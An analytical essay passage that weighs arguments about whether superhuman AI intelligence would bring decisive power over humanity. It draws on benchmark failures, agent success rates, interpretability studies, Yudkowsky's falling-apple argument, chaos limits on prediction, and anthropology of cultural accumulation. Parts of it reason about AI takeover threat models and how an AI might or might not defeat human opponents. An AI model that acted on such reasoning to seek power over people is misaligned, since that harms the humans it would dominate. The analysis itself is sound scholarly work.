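Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31 per cent involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23 per cent involved miscounting objects. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text. This seems to support Pinker, because a system with a single all-purpose intelligence should be able to apply it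 to pictures as well as text.

The exam exaggerates the weakness because of how its questions were selected. The team kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers agreed that a failure would be shocking. The exam therefore collects embarrassing failures but doesn't measure how common they are. People also make mistakes on easy tasks, such as proofreading their own writing.

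Reliability still matters for power, because plans have many steps. A system that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time, and never detects its mistakes, has a less than even chance of completing 23 steps in a row correctly. The odds can be much better if the system checks its work and can identify what went wrong.

OpenAI has published comparable figures about real work. In November 2026 OpenAI followed its September post with another, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on how its own researchers use AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. The figures are for tasks that the agents finished without human help:

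| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From August to mid-October the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise since March does not measure ability alone. If researchers had been giving the agents harder work as their trust grew, the rise would understate the agents' improvement.

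A gap between 79 and 25 per cent doesn't prove that the agents have separate abilities, because one task may be harder than the other. In the formula from Ho and colleagues, a model with a single capability gets high scores on easy benchmarks and low scores on difficult ones. Evidence for separate abilities comes from reversals, where one system beats another at one task and loses to it at a second. Claude and Gemini show a mild reversal between programming and images.

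The reversal between models and people is much larger. A model that surpasses nearly everyone at mathematics can be worse than a seven-year-old at counting mugs. No single ranking of tasks by difficulty fits both models and people, because some tasks that are hard for one are easy for the other. Pinker's objection to the phrase "human-level intelligence" has therefore held up well, and better than most of what he wrote about the programs of 2018. A single number can compare models with each other reasonably well, but it doesn't put them on the same scale as humans.

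Such blind spots make the decisive-advantage claim harder to defend, because an opponent would look for them. A machine could still win a conflict in which its blind spots never came up, and developers can remove a blind spot once somebody has found it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2023) showed that a search for blind spots can succeed. The researchers trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, and it won more than 97 per cent of their games. It lured KataGo into forming a large circular group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group, because KataGo failed to recognise the danger. The method was simple enough for human players to learn, and the program that discovered it was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it.

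### Puzzles nobody has practised

Testing Pinker's charge that AI systems can't leap to new problems requires problems that are really new. Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, to provide them. Language models did badly on these puzzles for five years. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model for most of 2024, solved about 5 per cent.

In December 2024 Chollet announced that another OpenAI model, o3, had scored 75.7 per cent. With 172 times as much computing power, it reached 87.5 per cent. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason at length before answering and included some of the public puzzles in its training. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks but did not consider o3 an AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles.

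He and his colleagues released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts, while the best models then available scored below 10 per cent. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had passed 50 per cent.

This history can be read in two ways. Developers of general models were not trying to build puzzle-solvers, but their systems kept doing far better on unfamiliar puzzles than earlier ones had, as a believer in general ability would predict. Yet each set of puzzles was easy for people and hard for machines when it appeared, and machines caught up partly by using a great deal of computing power and training on similar puzzles. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires a skill, and by that definition, using 172 times the computing power to gain another 12 points is not very intelligent. This inefficiency is less reassuring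 to someone worried about what machines can do, because the price of computing tends to fall.

### Gadgets inside the network

Pinker could accept everything a language model does and still say that it is a contraption of gadgets stored in one file. On this view, training installed thousands of modules at once. Since developers don't write a model's parts by hand, the only way to check whether it contains such modules is to look inside the network, which is the aim of interpretability research.

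Many language models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each word to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. The French company Mistral examined its own model in *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) and found no obvious division by subject. Texts on biology and philosophy went to much the same experts. The router's choices depended more on grammar and formatting, such as the indentation in computer code. So although the model has separate parts, they do not obviously match the internal specialisation that Goldfeder and colleagues allowed for, with laundry going to one module and proteins to another.

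Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues found more evidence for specialisation in *The LLM Language Network* (2024). Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing activity during real sentences with activity during strings of nonsense. The team used this method to identify the units in 18 language models that responded most strongly to sentences. Switching off those units badly damaged performance on language tasks, while switching off the same number of random units did not. The team also looked for similar networks for reasoning and for understanding other people's thoughts, and found them in some models but not others, whereas these networks vary much less between human brains.

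*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced the internal steps by which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. When the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, much of the processing took place in parts shared by all three languages, including one that represented smallness and another that represented the idea of an opposite. Other parts, specific to each language, then turned the result into the right word. The model shared more of its internal parts between languages than a smaller, less capable model did.

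The researchers also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer at about 92. Another handled only the last digits and determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. The last-digit pathway is a very clear example of a gadget because it encodes a single fact about arithmetic.

But Lindsey and colleagues found the same mechanism at work in texts that contained no sums. In a list of scientific references, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume came out in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The parts of the model that add 6 and 9 became active, without the model being instructed to add. The model showed similar activity on a table of astronomical measurements, where it had to predict when an observation ended.

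These are a few examples from one model, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Within those limits, the examples suggest that Pinker is right about what intelligence consists of but wrong about how the pieces are organised. He inferred that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, but the gadget that adds 6 and 9 is used in arithmetic, bibliography and astronomy, and would work in any other subject that required adding those digits. Fodor doubted that modules could explain open-ended reasoning, but training seems to have produced modules that are not confined to one domain.

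## A falling apple and a pinball: what can be inferred and predicted

Step 4 of the argument from intelligence to power is that more intelligence brings more knowledge. The extreme case is Laplace's demon, which Pinker contrasted with real minds. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every particle at one moment, and that can do all the necessary calculations. Such a being could work out the whole past and future. Laplace did not expect people to become anything like it. He thought that even astronomy, the best science of his day, gave only "a feeble idea of this intelligence" (quoted in Heninger and Johnson, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, 2023).

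Laplace's demon has the laws of nature, a complete description of the present and unlimited power to calculate. Only the power to calculate is intelligence. Laplace gave his demon the other two, but a real mind would have to get them by observation. A falling apple is a good test of how much a mind could learn about the laws from very little data, and a pinball machine tests how far ahead it could predict once it knew the laws perfectly.

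### Three frames of video

Yudkowsky made his boldest claim about inference in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with a moral. In the story, the average human IQ is 140, and one night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star each second. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits. They work out that the bits form a picture of a universe with different physics. Another picture arrives every ten years, and humanity eventually understands the senders well enough to outwit them.

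Yudkowsky argues that Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis", since Newton's might rank higher, but the superintelligence would be seriously considering it. It might guess the theory from the first frame, if that showed a bent blade of grass.

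He supports this by counting bits. On average, one bit of data can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so *n* bits can pick out one of 2ⁿ equally likely hypotheses. If general relativity takes 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) to write as a program, then 8,000 ideal bits would be enough to single it out. A 100-kilobyte compressed webcam picture holds a hundred times as many. Yudkowsky's standard of perfect efficiency is Solomonoff induction, which weighs hypotheses by simplicity and fit to the data, as AIXI does, but without AIXI's planning.

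Yudkowsky also states that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. This is a problem because most of the bits in the picture concern the colour of the apple, the wallpaper behind it and the noise in the camera, so the size of the file is a poor measure of how much evidence about gravity it contains.

His story supports a weaker claim than the moral he draws from it, because even a planet of Einsteins with decades to think has to wait for data. The first picture leaves the world's scientists with two rival theories, and they can't choose between them until the second picture arrives ten years later. After the third, they have to make a major revision to the theory they chose.

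The evidence on gravity in the apple video is easy to calculate. A camera that takes 30 frames a second sees an apple, dropped from rest at the first frame, fall like this:

| Frame | Distance fallen | Fall since the last frame | Increase in that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | | |
| 2 | 0.54 cm | 0.54 cm | |
| 3 | 2.18 cm | 1.63 cm | 1.09 cm |
| 4 | 4.90 cm | 2.72 cm | 1.09 cm |

The last column is the second difference in position. It equals *g* × (1/30)², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Three frames give one second difference, about 1.1 cm, which a webcam can easily measure. But any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so testing whether the acceleration is constant requires at least four frames.

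At the Earth's surface, general relativity corrects Newton's theory by a fraction of about GM/(Rc²), where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. This fraction is 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or a little under one part in a billion, so the correction to the 1.1 cm second difference is less than a tenth of the width of an atom. Even if each pixel covered a millimetre and the software could measure the second difference to a hundredth of a pixel, the measurement would be more than a million times too coarse to detect the correction. Averaging reduces random error only with the square root of the number of measurements, so the machine would need nearly two trillion of them, or about 1,800 years of continuous video.

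Even that would not settle the matter, because a correction of this size cannot be distinguished from a slight difference in the strength of gravity, which varies by about half a per cent between the equator and the poles.

### The physicist's reply

In April 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal answered Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal accepts that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames. From two frames it might work out that the red patch is a solid three-dimensional object, because points near the middle of a turning apple shift more than points at its edge. From three it might form the idea of acceleration. But the returns then fall off quickly, and the twenty-first frame adds little to the first twenty.

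Two apples falling side by side attract each other, but too weakly for a viewer to see. They fall at the same rate and do not visibly move towards each other, so to a viewer who knows nothing of the Earth they look like evidence against the idea that masses attract. If each apple has a mass of 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. With nothing else acting on them, each would move roughly a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. The reply gives about a tenth of this distance because of a slip in dividing by the mass, which does not affect the argument. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

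To explain the fall by attraction, the machine would have to suppose that an object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in view lies outside the picture. That supposition is correct, but several simpler explanations fit the video equally well. For example, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or things might naturally accelerate downwards.

Another of titotal's alternatives is that the camera is in a spaceship accelerating steadily upwards. This helps Yudkowsky a little, because Einstein built general relativity on the idea that a person in a closed room cannot tell steady acceleration from gravity, and a brilliant mind that saw an apple and a leaf fall together might think of it too. But spacetime inside such a ship is flat, and the older theory of special relativity describes it completely. General relativity's distinctive claim is that matter curves spacetime,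 which shows up in how gravity varies from place to place. Over a height of one metre, gravity weakens by about three parts in ten million, far too little for a webcam to detect.

The reply includes what look like photographs of an apple and some grass. Near the end, readers learn that both were made with computer graphics software, without using Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity. A machine that sees only pictures therefore cannot be sure that the laws behind them are the laws of nature.

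### Thinking of a theory and having grounds for it

Much of this dispute comes from two readings of the same sentence. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the frames would make the right theories probable. Yudkowsky's wording claims less than that, only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses under consideration. Bayes' rule separates the two. For general relativity (GR) and Newton's theory (N), given some data,

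P(GR | data) / P(N | data) = [P(GR) / P(N)] × [P(data | GR) / P(data | N)].

The first bracket is the ratio of the priors. The second compares how well each theory predicted the data. For three frames of a falling apple, the theories' predictions differ by less than any camera could detect, so the second bracket is effectively 1 and the odds are the same after the video as before it.

On the weaker reading, Yudkowsky is probably right. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, long before physicists had a use for it. A machine that had explored mathematics thoroughly might have the equations of general relativity on its list before it saw any webcam footage. But then the footage of the apple would contribute almost nothing, and the example wouldn't support the larger point about efficient use of data.

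Defenders of the stronger reading turn to the priors. They argue that general relativity may be as simple as Newton's theory, or simpler, for a mind that finds curved geometry natural. Its central equation fits on one line:

G_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν.

The left side describes how spacetime curves and the right side describes the matter and energy in it. The equation is very hard to solve, but Solomonoff induction in its pure form penalises only the length of a theory, not the work needed to use it. Newton's theory may look simpler partly because schools teach flat space as if it needed no explanation.

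This is a fair point about human habits, but the symbols on that line abbreviate a great deal of mathematics. The rule that things speed up downwards at a constant rate also explains the video, and it is much shorter than either theory. A preference for simplicity favours that rule until some observation contradicts it. Einstein had such observations, or at least theories that summarised them. He knew from electromagnetism that light has a fixed speed, and general relativity is a much more natural next step for someone with good evidence for special relativity.

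A more ambitious defence starts from the existence of apples. Apples need chemistry, sunlight and a planet, and a webcam needs somebody to build it. Perhaps few simple sets of laws produce universes that contain all this. A machine with unlimited computing power could simulate every candidate and keep those in which someone points a camera at a falling apple. Every detail of the picture would then be evidence about physics. Yudkowsky describes the theoretical limit on inference in roughly these terms. But each hypothesis must also specify which planet the camera is on and what it is looking at, which also takes bits. Nobody has shown that general relativity would rank above the alternatives, and no physical computer could simulate all those universes, so this is a rather weak defence of what an actual machine could do.

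A webcam image of water drops on an apple gives little reason to infer relativity. The most physical suggestion is to start from the light, which the drops bend, because the study of light leads to electromagnetism, and electromagnetism led Einstein to relativity. But a webcam records only three broad bands of colour at each point, and seventeenth-century optics already explains how a drop bends light.

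The evidence that favoured general relativity came from specialised observations. Astronomers had found that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1919 they photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found that the Sun's gravity bends starlight by about the amount Einstein had calculated, 1.75 arcseconds. Anyone can now look these numbers up, and titotal grants that no real AI would have as little data as the one in the thought experiment. An AI that can read starts with the results of several centuries of observation, so the practical question is how much more it could work out by thinking alone.

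### Models that have never read Einstein

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis proposed testing this by training a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The test would be easier than it sounds, because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and his argument about acceleration and gravity, but it would still require a considerable leap.

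Modern models can't take the test because their training data contains the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which an open model from OpenAI had to identify which of two accounts in a scientific dispute reinterpreted the known facts. It chose correctly 87 per cent of the time with the original names, but its score fell to about 50 per cent, the level of chance, when the researchers renamed everything. On relativity, however, it scored 100 per cent in both cases, apparently because it could recognise the formula 1/√(1 − *v*²) even with the quantities renamed.

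Several people have therefore trained models on old texts alone. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes the results so far. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900. He prompted it with descriptions of experiments that classical physics could not explain, and with Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. When prompted with the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. It did not develop the idea further, and mostly it produced plausible period prose without understanding how the phenomena were related.

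These failures show very little about what a superintelligence could do. Hla's later version, *GPT-1905*, has 3.29 billion adjustable parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens, or word fragments, from books and newspapers. GPT-3, released in 2020, had more than fifty times as many parameters. A lack of old text is part of the problem. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. That date is too late for a test of relativity. 张 also reports that the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because digital archives contain wrong dates and stray modern material. An apparent rediscovery would need careful checking for later text in the training data.

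In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that bigger models of the same kind would fail too. Zahavy distinguishes deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, from induction, which finds rules in many examples, and abduction, which invents a new explanation. Einstein had too few data to reach general relativity by induction, and deduction could not supply its premises, so he must have made an abductive "jump". Zahavy holds that language models are structurally incapable of making such a jump.

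The historical half of this argument partly supports Yudkowsky, because it means a mind with the right ideas can get far with little data. The half about language models looks premature. In May 2026 an AI disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, described the result as real conceptual progress, but added that the AI had still combined ideas from the existing literature.

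Mullainathan has also shown that a model can predict well without learning the underlying law. He recounts that he and his colleagues gave a model the motions of many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's law of gravity, and then checked what law it had learned. It had learned a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. Such a model could forecast orbits much like those it had seen and still be useless for planning a flight to a new kind of system. More data of the same sort would not necessarily help, since the model already had plenty.

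A program can find a real law when people set up the problem for it. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University wrote one that recovered the law of energy conservation from the motion of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. They did a large part of the work themselves by giving the program measured positions instead of raw video and telling it to look for quantities that stay constant. But even someone who knows the exact law of a double pendulum's motion can't predict where it will be after a minute of vigorous swinging.

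### Twelve bounces

The double pendulum is chaotic, so a tiny error in measuring its starting position grows exponentially as it moves. Chaos is a problem for Laplace's demon because the demon needs to know the present perfectly, and no measurement is perfect. The clearest worked example is pinball. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) uses the game to show that, on some tasks, there is a limit to how well any intelligence can do.

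His version of the game has three disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each disk has radius R, and the gap between any two is L. The ball bounces off the disks as light bounces off a mirror, and the player tries to keep it among them for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the centre by a distance *b*. It strikes the disk at an angle θ from the point that a head-on ball would hit, so *b* = R sin θ. A second ball follows a parallel path a tiny distance d*b* to one side. The gap between them grows as follows:

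1. The second ball strikes a slightly different part of the curve, at an angle that differs by dθ. From *b* = R sin θ, it follows that d*b* = R cos θ dθ.
2. Turning a mirror through an angle turns the reflected light through twice that angle, so the two balls leave in directions that differ by 2dθ.
3. They travel at least the distance L to the next disk, and by then they are at least 2L dθ apart.
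4. Replacing dθ with d*b*/(R cos θ) gives a gap of 2L d*b*/(R cos θ). Since cos θ is never more than 1, the gap is at least (2L/R) d*b*.

With disks of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five and *N* bounces multiply it by at least 5ᴺ. Since 5¹² is about 244 million, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball is about to hit the next disk in the middle, the other will miss it.

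Turning the formula round gives the number of bounces that a player can predict before an initial error *e* grows to 2 cm:

*N* = log(2 cm / *e*) / log 5.

| Initial error | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| Width of an atom | 11.9 |

Predicting each further bounce requires five times the precision, so instruments a thousand times more precise add only about four bounces. More thinking adds none, because the geometry is school-level and a laptop can already compute it to any number of digits. Heninger allows that a superintelligence might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces by designing better cameras and smoother disks.

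He calls 12 bounces a limit in principle and cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, according to which a more precise position means a less precise velocity. That limit is too strict for a heavy steel ball. Gravitational-wave detectors already register movements of their 40-kilogram mirrors far smaller than an atomic nucleus. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the uncertainty principle would allow an initial error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which gives about 22 bounces. This correction supports his argument more than it weakens it, because even a machine that located the ball to within a ten-millionth of an atom's width, and somehow also had a map of every atomic bump on the disks, could predict only ten more bounces.

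Heninger and Johnson generalise from this that a superintelligence can have little room to outperform humans when the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that neither can do it well. Many forecasts are in the second group because they involve chaotic systems.

### Two weeks of weather

The atmosphere is the best-known chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, when they do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the place and season. Meteorologists generally put the theoretical limit on forecasting at about two weeks.

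That figure goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who argued in 1969 that the atmosphere might be even less forgiving than pinball. In pinball, better instruments always gain a little more time. In the atmosphere, small swirls of air change faster than large ones, and errors in the small ones spread to the large. Suppose that forecasters can see only the largest weather systems, and that this gives them 10 days. Suppose also that a swirl an eighth of the size lasts a quarter as long, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. Measuring the next smaller swirls then adds 2.5 days, the next smaller ones about 0.6 of a day, and so on. The total is

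10 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 13.3 days,

however fine the measurements become. The starting figures are only illustrative, but they show how a forecast could have a fixed horizon that no amount of precision would move very far.

Machine learning has improved forecasts within this horizon. In December 2024 Google DeepMind published GenCast, a model trained on decades of past weather that beat the leading conventional system on most measures up to 15 days ahead. Its successor, WeatherNext 2, released in November 2025, improved on Google's earlier model over the same 15-day range. Both give a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities, so a useful forecast for day 15 might be that heavy rain is twice as likely as usual. They can't reliably predict whether it will rain in one town that afternoon.

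A 2025 result challenges the two-week limit. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim took GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, and adjusted the starting weather conditions it was given until its forecasts matched what happened later. The adjustments cut the average error at 10 days by 86 per cent, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. If the real atmosphere behaves like the model, most of today's error comes from poor measurement, and a superintelligence with better instruments could forecast the weather a month ahead.

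There are two reasons for caution. First, Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find the right starting point, so nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance. Second, models of this type may not be chaotic enough. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested another one, Pangu-Weather, and found that very small errors did not grow rapidly in it, whereas they do in detailed physical simulations. A model without that growth would make the atmosphere look predictable forever. When Vonich and Hakim gave their improved starting points to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent, at four days, which suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for faults in GraphCast. Their results therefore do not refute the two-week limit, although its exact length is less certain than it used to seem.

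Chaos also leaves many things predictable. We can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict which days it will rain next July. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding such statistical patterns. They add that in some systems even the statistics change unpredictably, and they suspect that parts of the human brain are like this, which might make people harder to manipulate.

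### Playing without prediction

People can still get very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They avoid the part of the table where nobody can predict the ball, so the limit on prediction hardly lowers their scores.

The main objection from readers of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* was that intelligence is less about forecasting than about acting in ways that work across many possible futures. People build roofs, for example, without being able to predict next month's weather. A sensible AI asked for a plan would likewise avoid plans that depend on unpredictable things.

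Feedback makes an even bigger difference than avoidance. Suppose that a player with the three disks can see the ball after every bounce and nudge it to within a millimetre of the intended path. The error grows to perhaps five or ten millimetres by the next bounce, and the player corrects it to within one millimetre again. A steady hand is precise enough to keep the ball among the disks indefinitely this way, whereas 12 bounces without nudges require a launch accurate to the width of an atom.

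One reader went further and called chaotic systems "steerable", because a very small push can have a very large effect. NASA used this in the early 1980s to send ISEE-3, an old satellite with little fuel left, to a comet. The combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun makes some orbits extremely sensitive to small changes, so engineers could redirect the satellite with a series of small burns and five passes by the Moon. It flew through the comet's tail in 1985.

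But steering also requires forecasts and repeated corrections. The engineers could calculate what each burn would do, track the satellite and correct its course. Somebody trying to push a storm away from a city would have to forecast the effect of the push days ahead, then keep measuring and pushing, because control over a chaotic system ends when contact with it does. Other agents may also be pushing back, and they may need much less intelligence to undo a disturbance than it took to design it.

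An opponent can also be unpredictable on purpose. At rock-paper-scissors, a child who picks each move by rolling a die will, on average, win as often as a superintelligent opponent. This defence works only in games where a random move is as good as any other, and someone who chose chess moves this way would lose to a beginner.

These cases refute the omnipotence claim. No mind could confirm general relativity from three frames of a falling apple, and no planner can guarantee a dry afternoon in London six weeks from now without controlling the weather. The cases are weaker evidence against the decisive-advantage claim, because a real AI would have libraries and instruments rather than three frames of video, and chaos would limit its opponents too. Chaos also doesn't rule out powerful planning, since humans live in the same chaotic world and have still reached the Moon and survived winters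 in Antarctica. Chaos would protect humanity only if every workable way to defeat humanity depended on something the attacker couldn't predict, avoid or control, and nobody has shown this.

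## Humans and other apes: whether intelligence explains human dominance

People who argue that intelligence brings power usually point to the other great apes. Chimpanzees and gorillas are stronger than humans, but their survival depends largely on what humans do to their forests. Bostrom writes of his book *Superintelligence*, "Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but we have cleverer brains." He infers that our fate would come to depend on a machine superintelligence, just as the gorillas' fate depends on us.

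The inference depends on the unstated premise that the intelligence of individual humans made the difference. If humans owe their position to something else that gorillas lack, such as a store of knowledge from earlier generations, then a machine cleverer than any one person would not automatically dominate us as we dominate gorillas. Elsewhere, Bostrom credits our brains with social organisation and the accumulation of technical and scientific advances. But this treats accumulation as a result of having good brains, while some anthropologists think accumulation is most of the explanation for human dominance.

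### Accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that culture explains human dominance. Clarke and Heyes (2016) explain in their review of the book, *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, that Henrich thinks individual humans are not especially clever. Somebody makes a tool, somebody in the next generation improves it, and eventually the tool is better than anything one person could devise in a lifetime. People can use it without knowing why it works.

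*The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* recounts Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. People make it edible by long leaching and toasting. Doses too small to taste still do serious harm over the years, so a clever cook who tasted the root halfway through and skipped the remaining steps would save a lot of work but slowly poison the family.

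The timing also favours culture, because human power over other species has grown enormously while human brains have stayed much the same. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, write that behaviourally modern humans were living in Africa by 70,000 years ago. Their brains were about as large as ours, but for most of the time since then, the survival of gorillas did not depend on humans.

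Boyd and colleagues were arguing partly against Pinker, who holds, with the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, that humans occupy a "cognitive niche". On this view, other animals have mechanisms for particular problems, while humans can also reason about cause and effect, and so can invent traps, weapons and poisons suited to wherever they live. This is a surprising view for a critic of general intelligence, since it puts Pinker closer to Yudkowsky than to Henrich on why humans dominate other animals. Henrich's account would better support Pinker's warning that knowledge comes slowly and one domain at a time.

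### Explorers who starved

Explorers have unintentionally tested how well intelligent people survive without local knowledge. In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain with two ships, a large library and food for three years to look for the North West Passage. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. When food ran short the men set out on foot, and all 129 members of the expedition died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Inuit name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", and, as Boyd points out in *Culture*, the Central Inuit have raised children in the region for at least 700 years.

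The Inuit knew how to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow and wait beside it in the dark with a harpoon. They made winter footwear in five layers. They had only driftwood, horn and antler for bows, which break easily under tension, so they lashed a web of sinew along the back of the bow to take the strain. Boyd and colleagues don't think readers could work all this out for themselves on a freezing beach in November.

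In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, near a creek where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The Yandruwandha ate nardoo, a fern that contains an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1. Their preparation removed the enzyme, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*. The explorers copied the nardoo cakes without using this preparation, and Burke and Wills both died of malnutrition. Burke had rudely refused gifts of food from people he considered inferior, according to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*. The group's only survivor, John King, went to find the Yandruwandha, who fed him for months until a rescue party came.

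A lack of Inuit skills may not fully explain why Franklin's men died. The Inuit hunted in small groups, and 129 sick men on one stretch of coast might have starved even with those skills. Still, all these explorers had the same kind of brain as the local people, so a difference in brains can't explain who survived. For the same reason, we can't tell from these cases how much a far better brain would have helped.

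Roald Amundsen's expedition may be more relevant to AI. He spent two winters on King William Island from 1903. Boyd and colleagues recount that he asked the Netsilik, the local Inuit, to teach him to sew clothes from animal skins, catch seals and handle sled dogs. His expedition survived and became the first to sail through the Northwest Passage. The skills had taken many generations to develop, but Amundsen, a capable learner with good teachers, learned enough of them in two years.

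### Do small populations lose their tools?

If culture matters this much, people cut off from others might lose technology even though their intelligence stays the same. Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas separated from mainland Australia about 10,000 to 12,000 years ago. He wrote that Tasmanians lost bone tools over some 8,000 years, and probably cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs.

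He explained the loss with a simple model. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most do worse than their model and a few, by luck or talent, do better. The next generation then copies the best of them. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*),

where α is how far a typical learner falls short, β is how much learners vary, and *N* is the number of people who learn from one another. A larger *N* makes it likelier that somebody surpasses the old master. Skill holds steady when the expression equals zero, and below that population it declines. If α is seven times β, the population needs about 620 people to keep the skill. If the skill is harder to copy and α is eight times β, it needs about 1,700.

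The Tasmanian evidence for this model is poor. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, point out that bone points are the only artefacts that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making seaworthy bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. They also found eight studies that had compared population size with at least one other explanation for cultural complexity, and only two of these supported an effect of population.

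Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that most of these studies measured the wrong population. The model depends on how many people share information, and a small band that often meets its neighbours belongs to a much larger group than the band itself. They also defended the assumption that people copy the most skilled. Vaesen and colleagues had shown that the effect disappears if children learn only from their parents, but if even a small share of learning is from the most skilled person, the effect returns, though it is slower. The reply left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

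Other evidence is mixed. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Mark Collard, one of the critics, had himself compared 40 farming and herding societies with Ruttle and other colleagues, and found that larger ones had more varied and more complex tools. By contrast, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing earlier participants' work. The planes improved over the generations when each person learned from one predecessor, but not when they learned from two or four, perhaps because several designs were too much to keep in mind.

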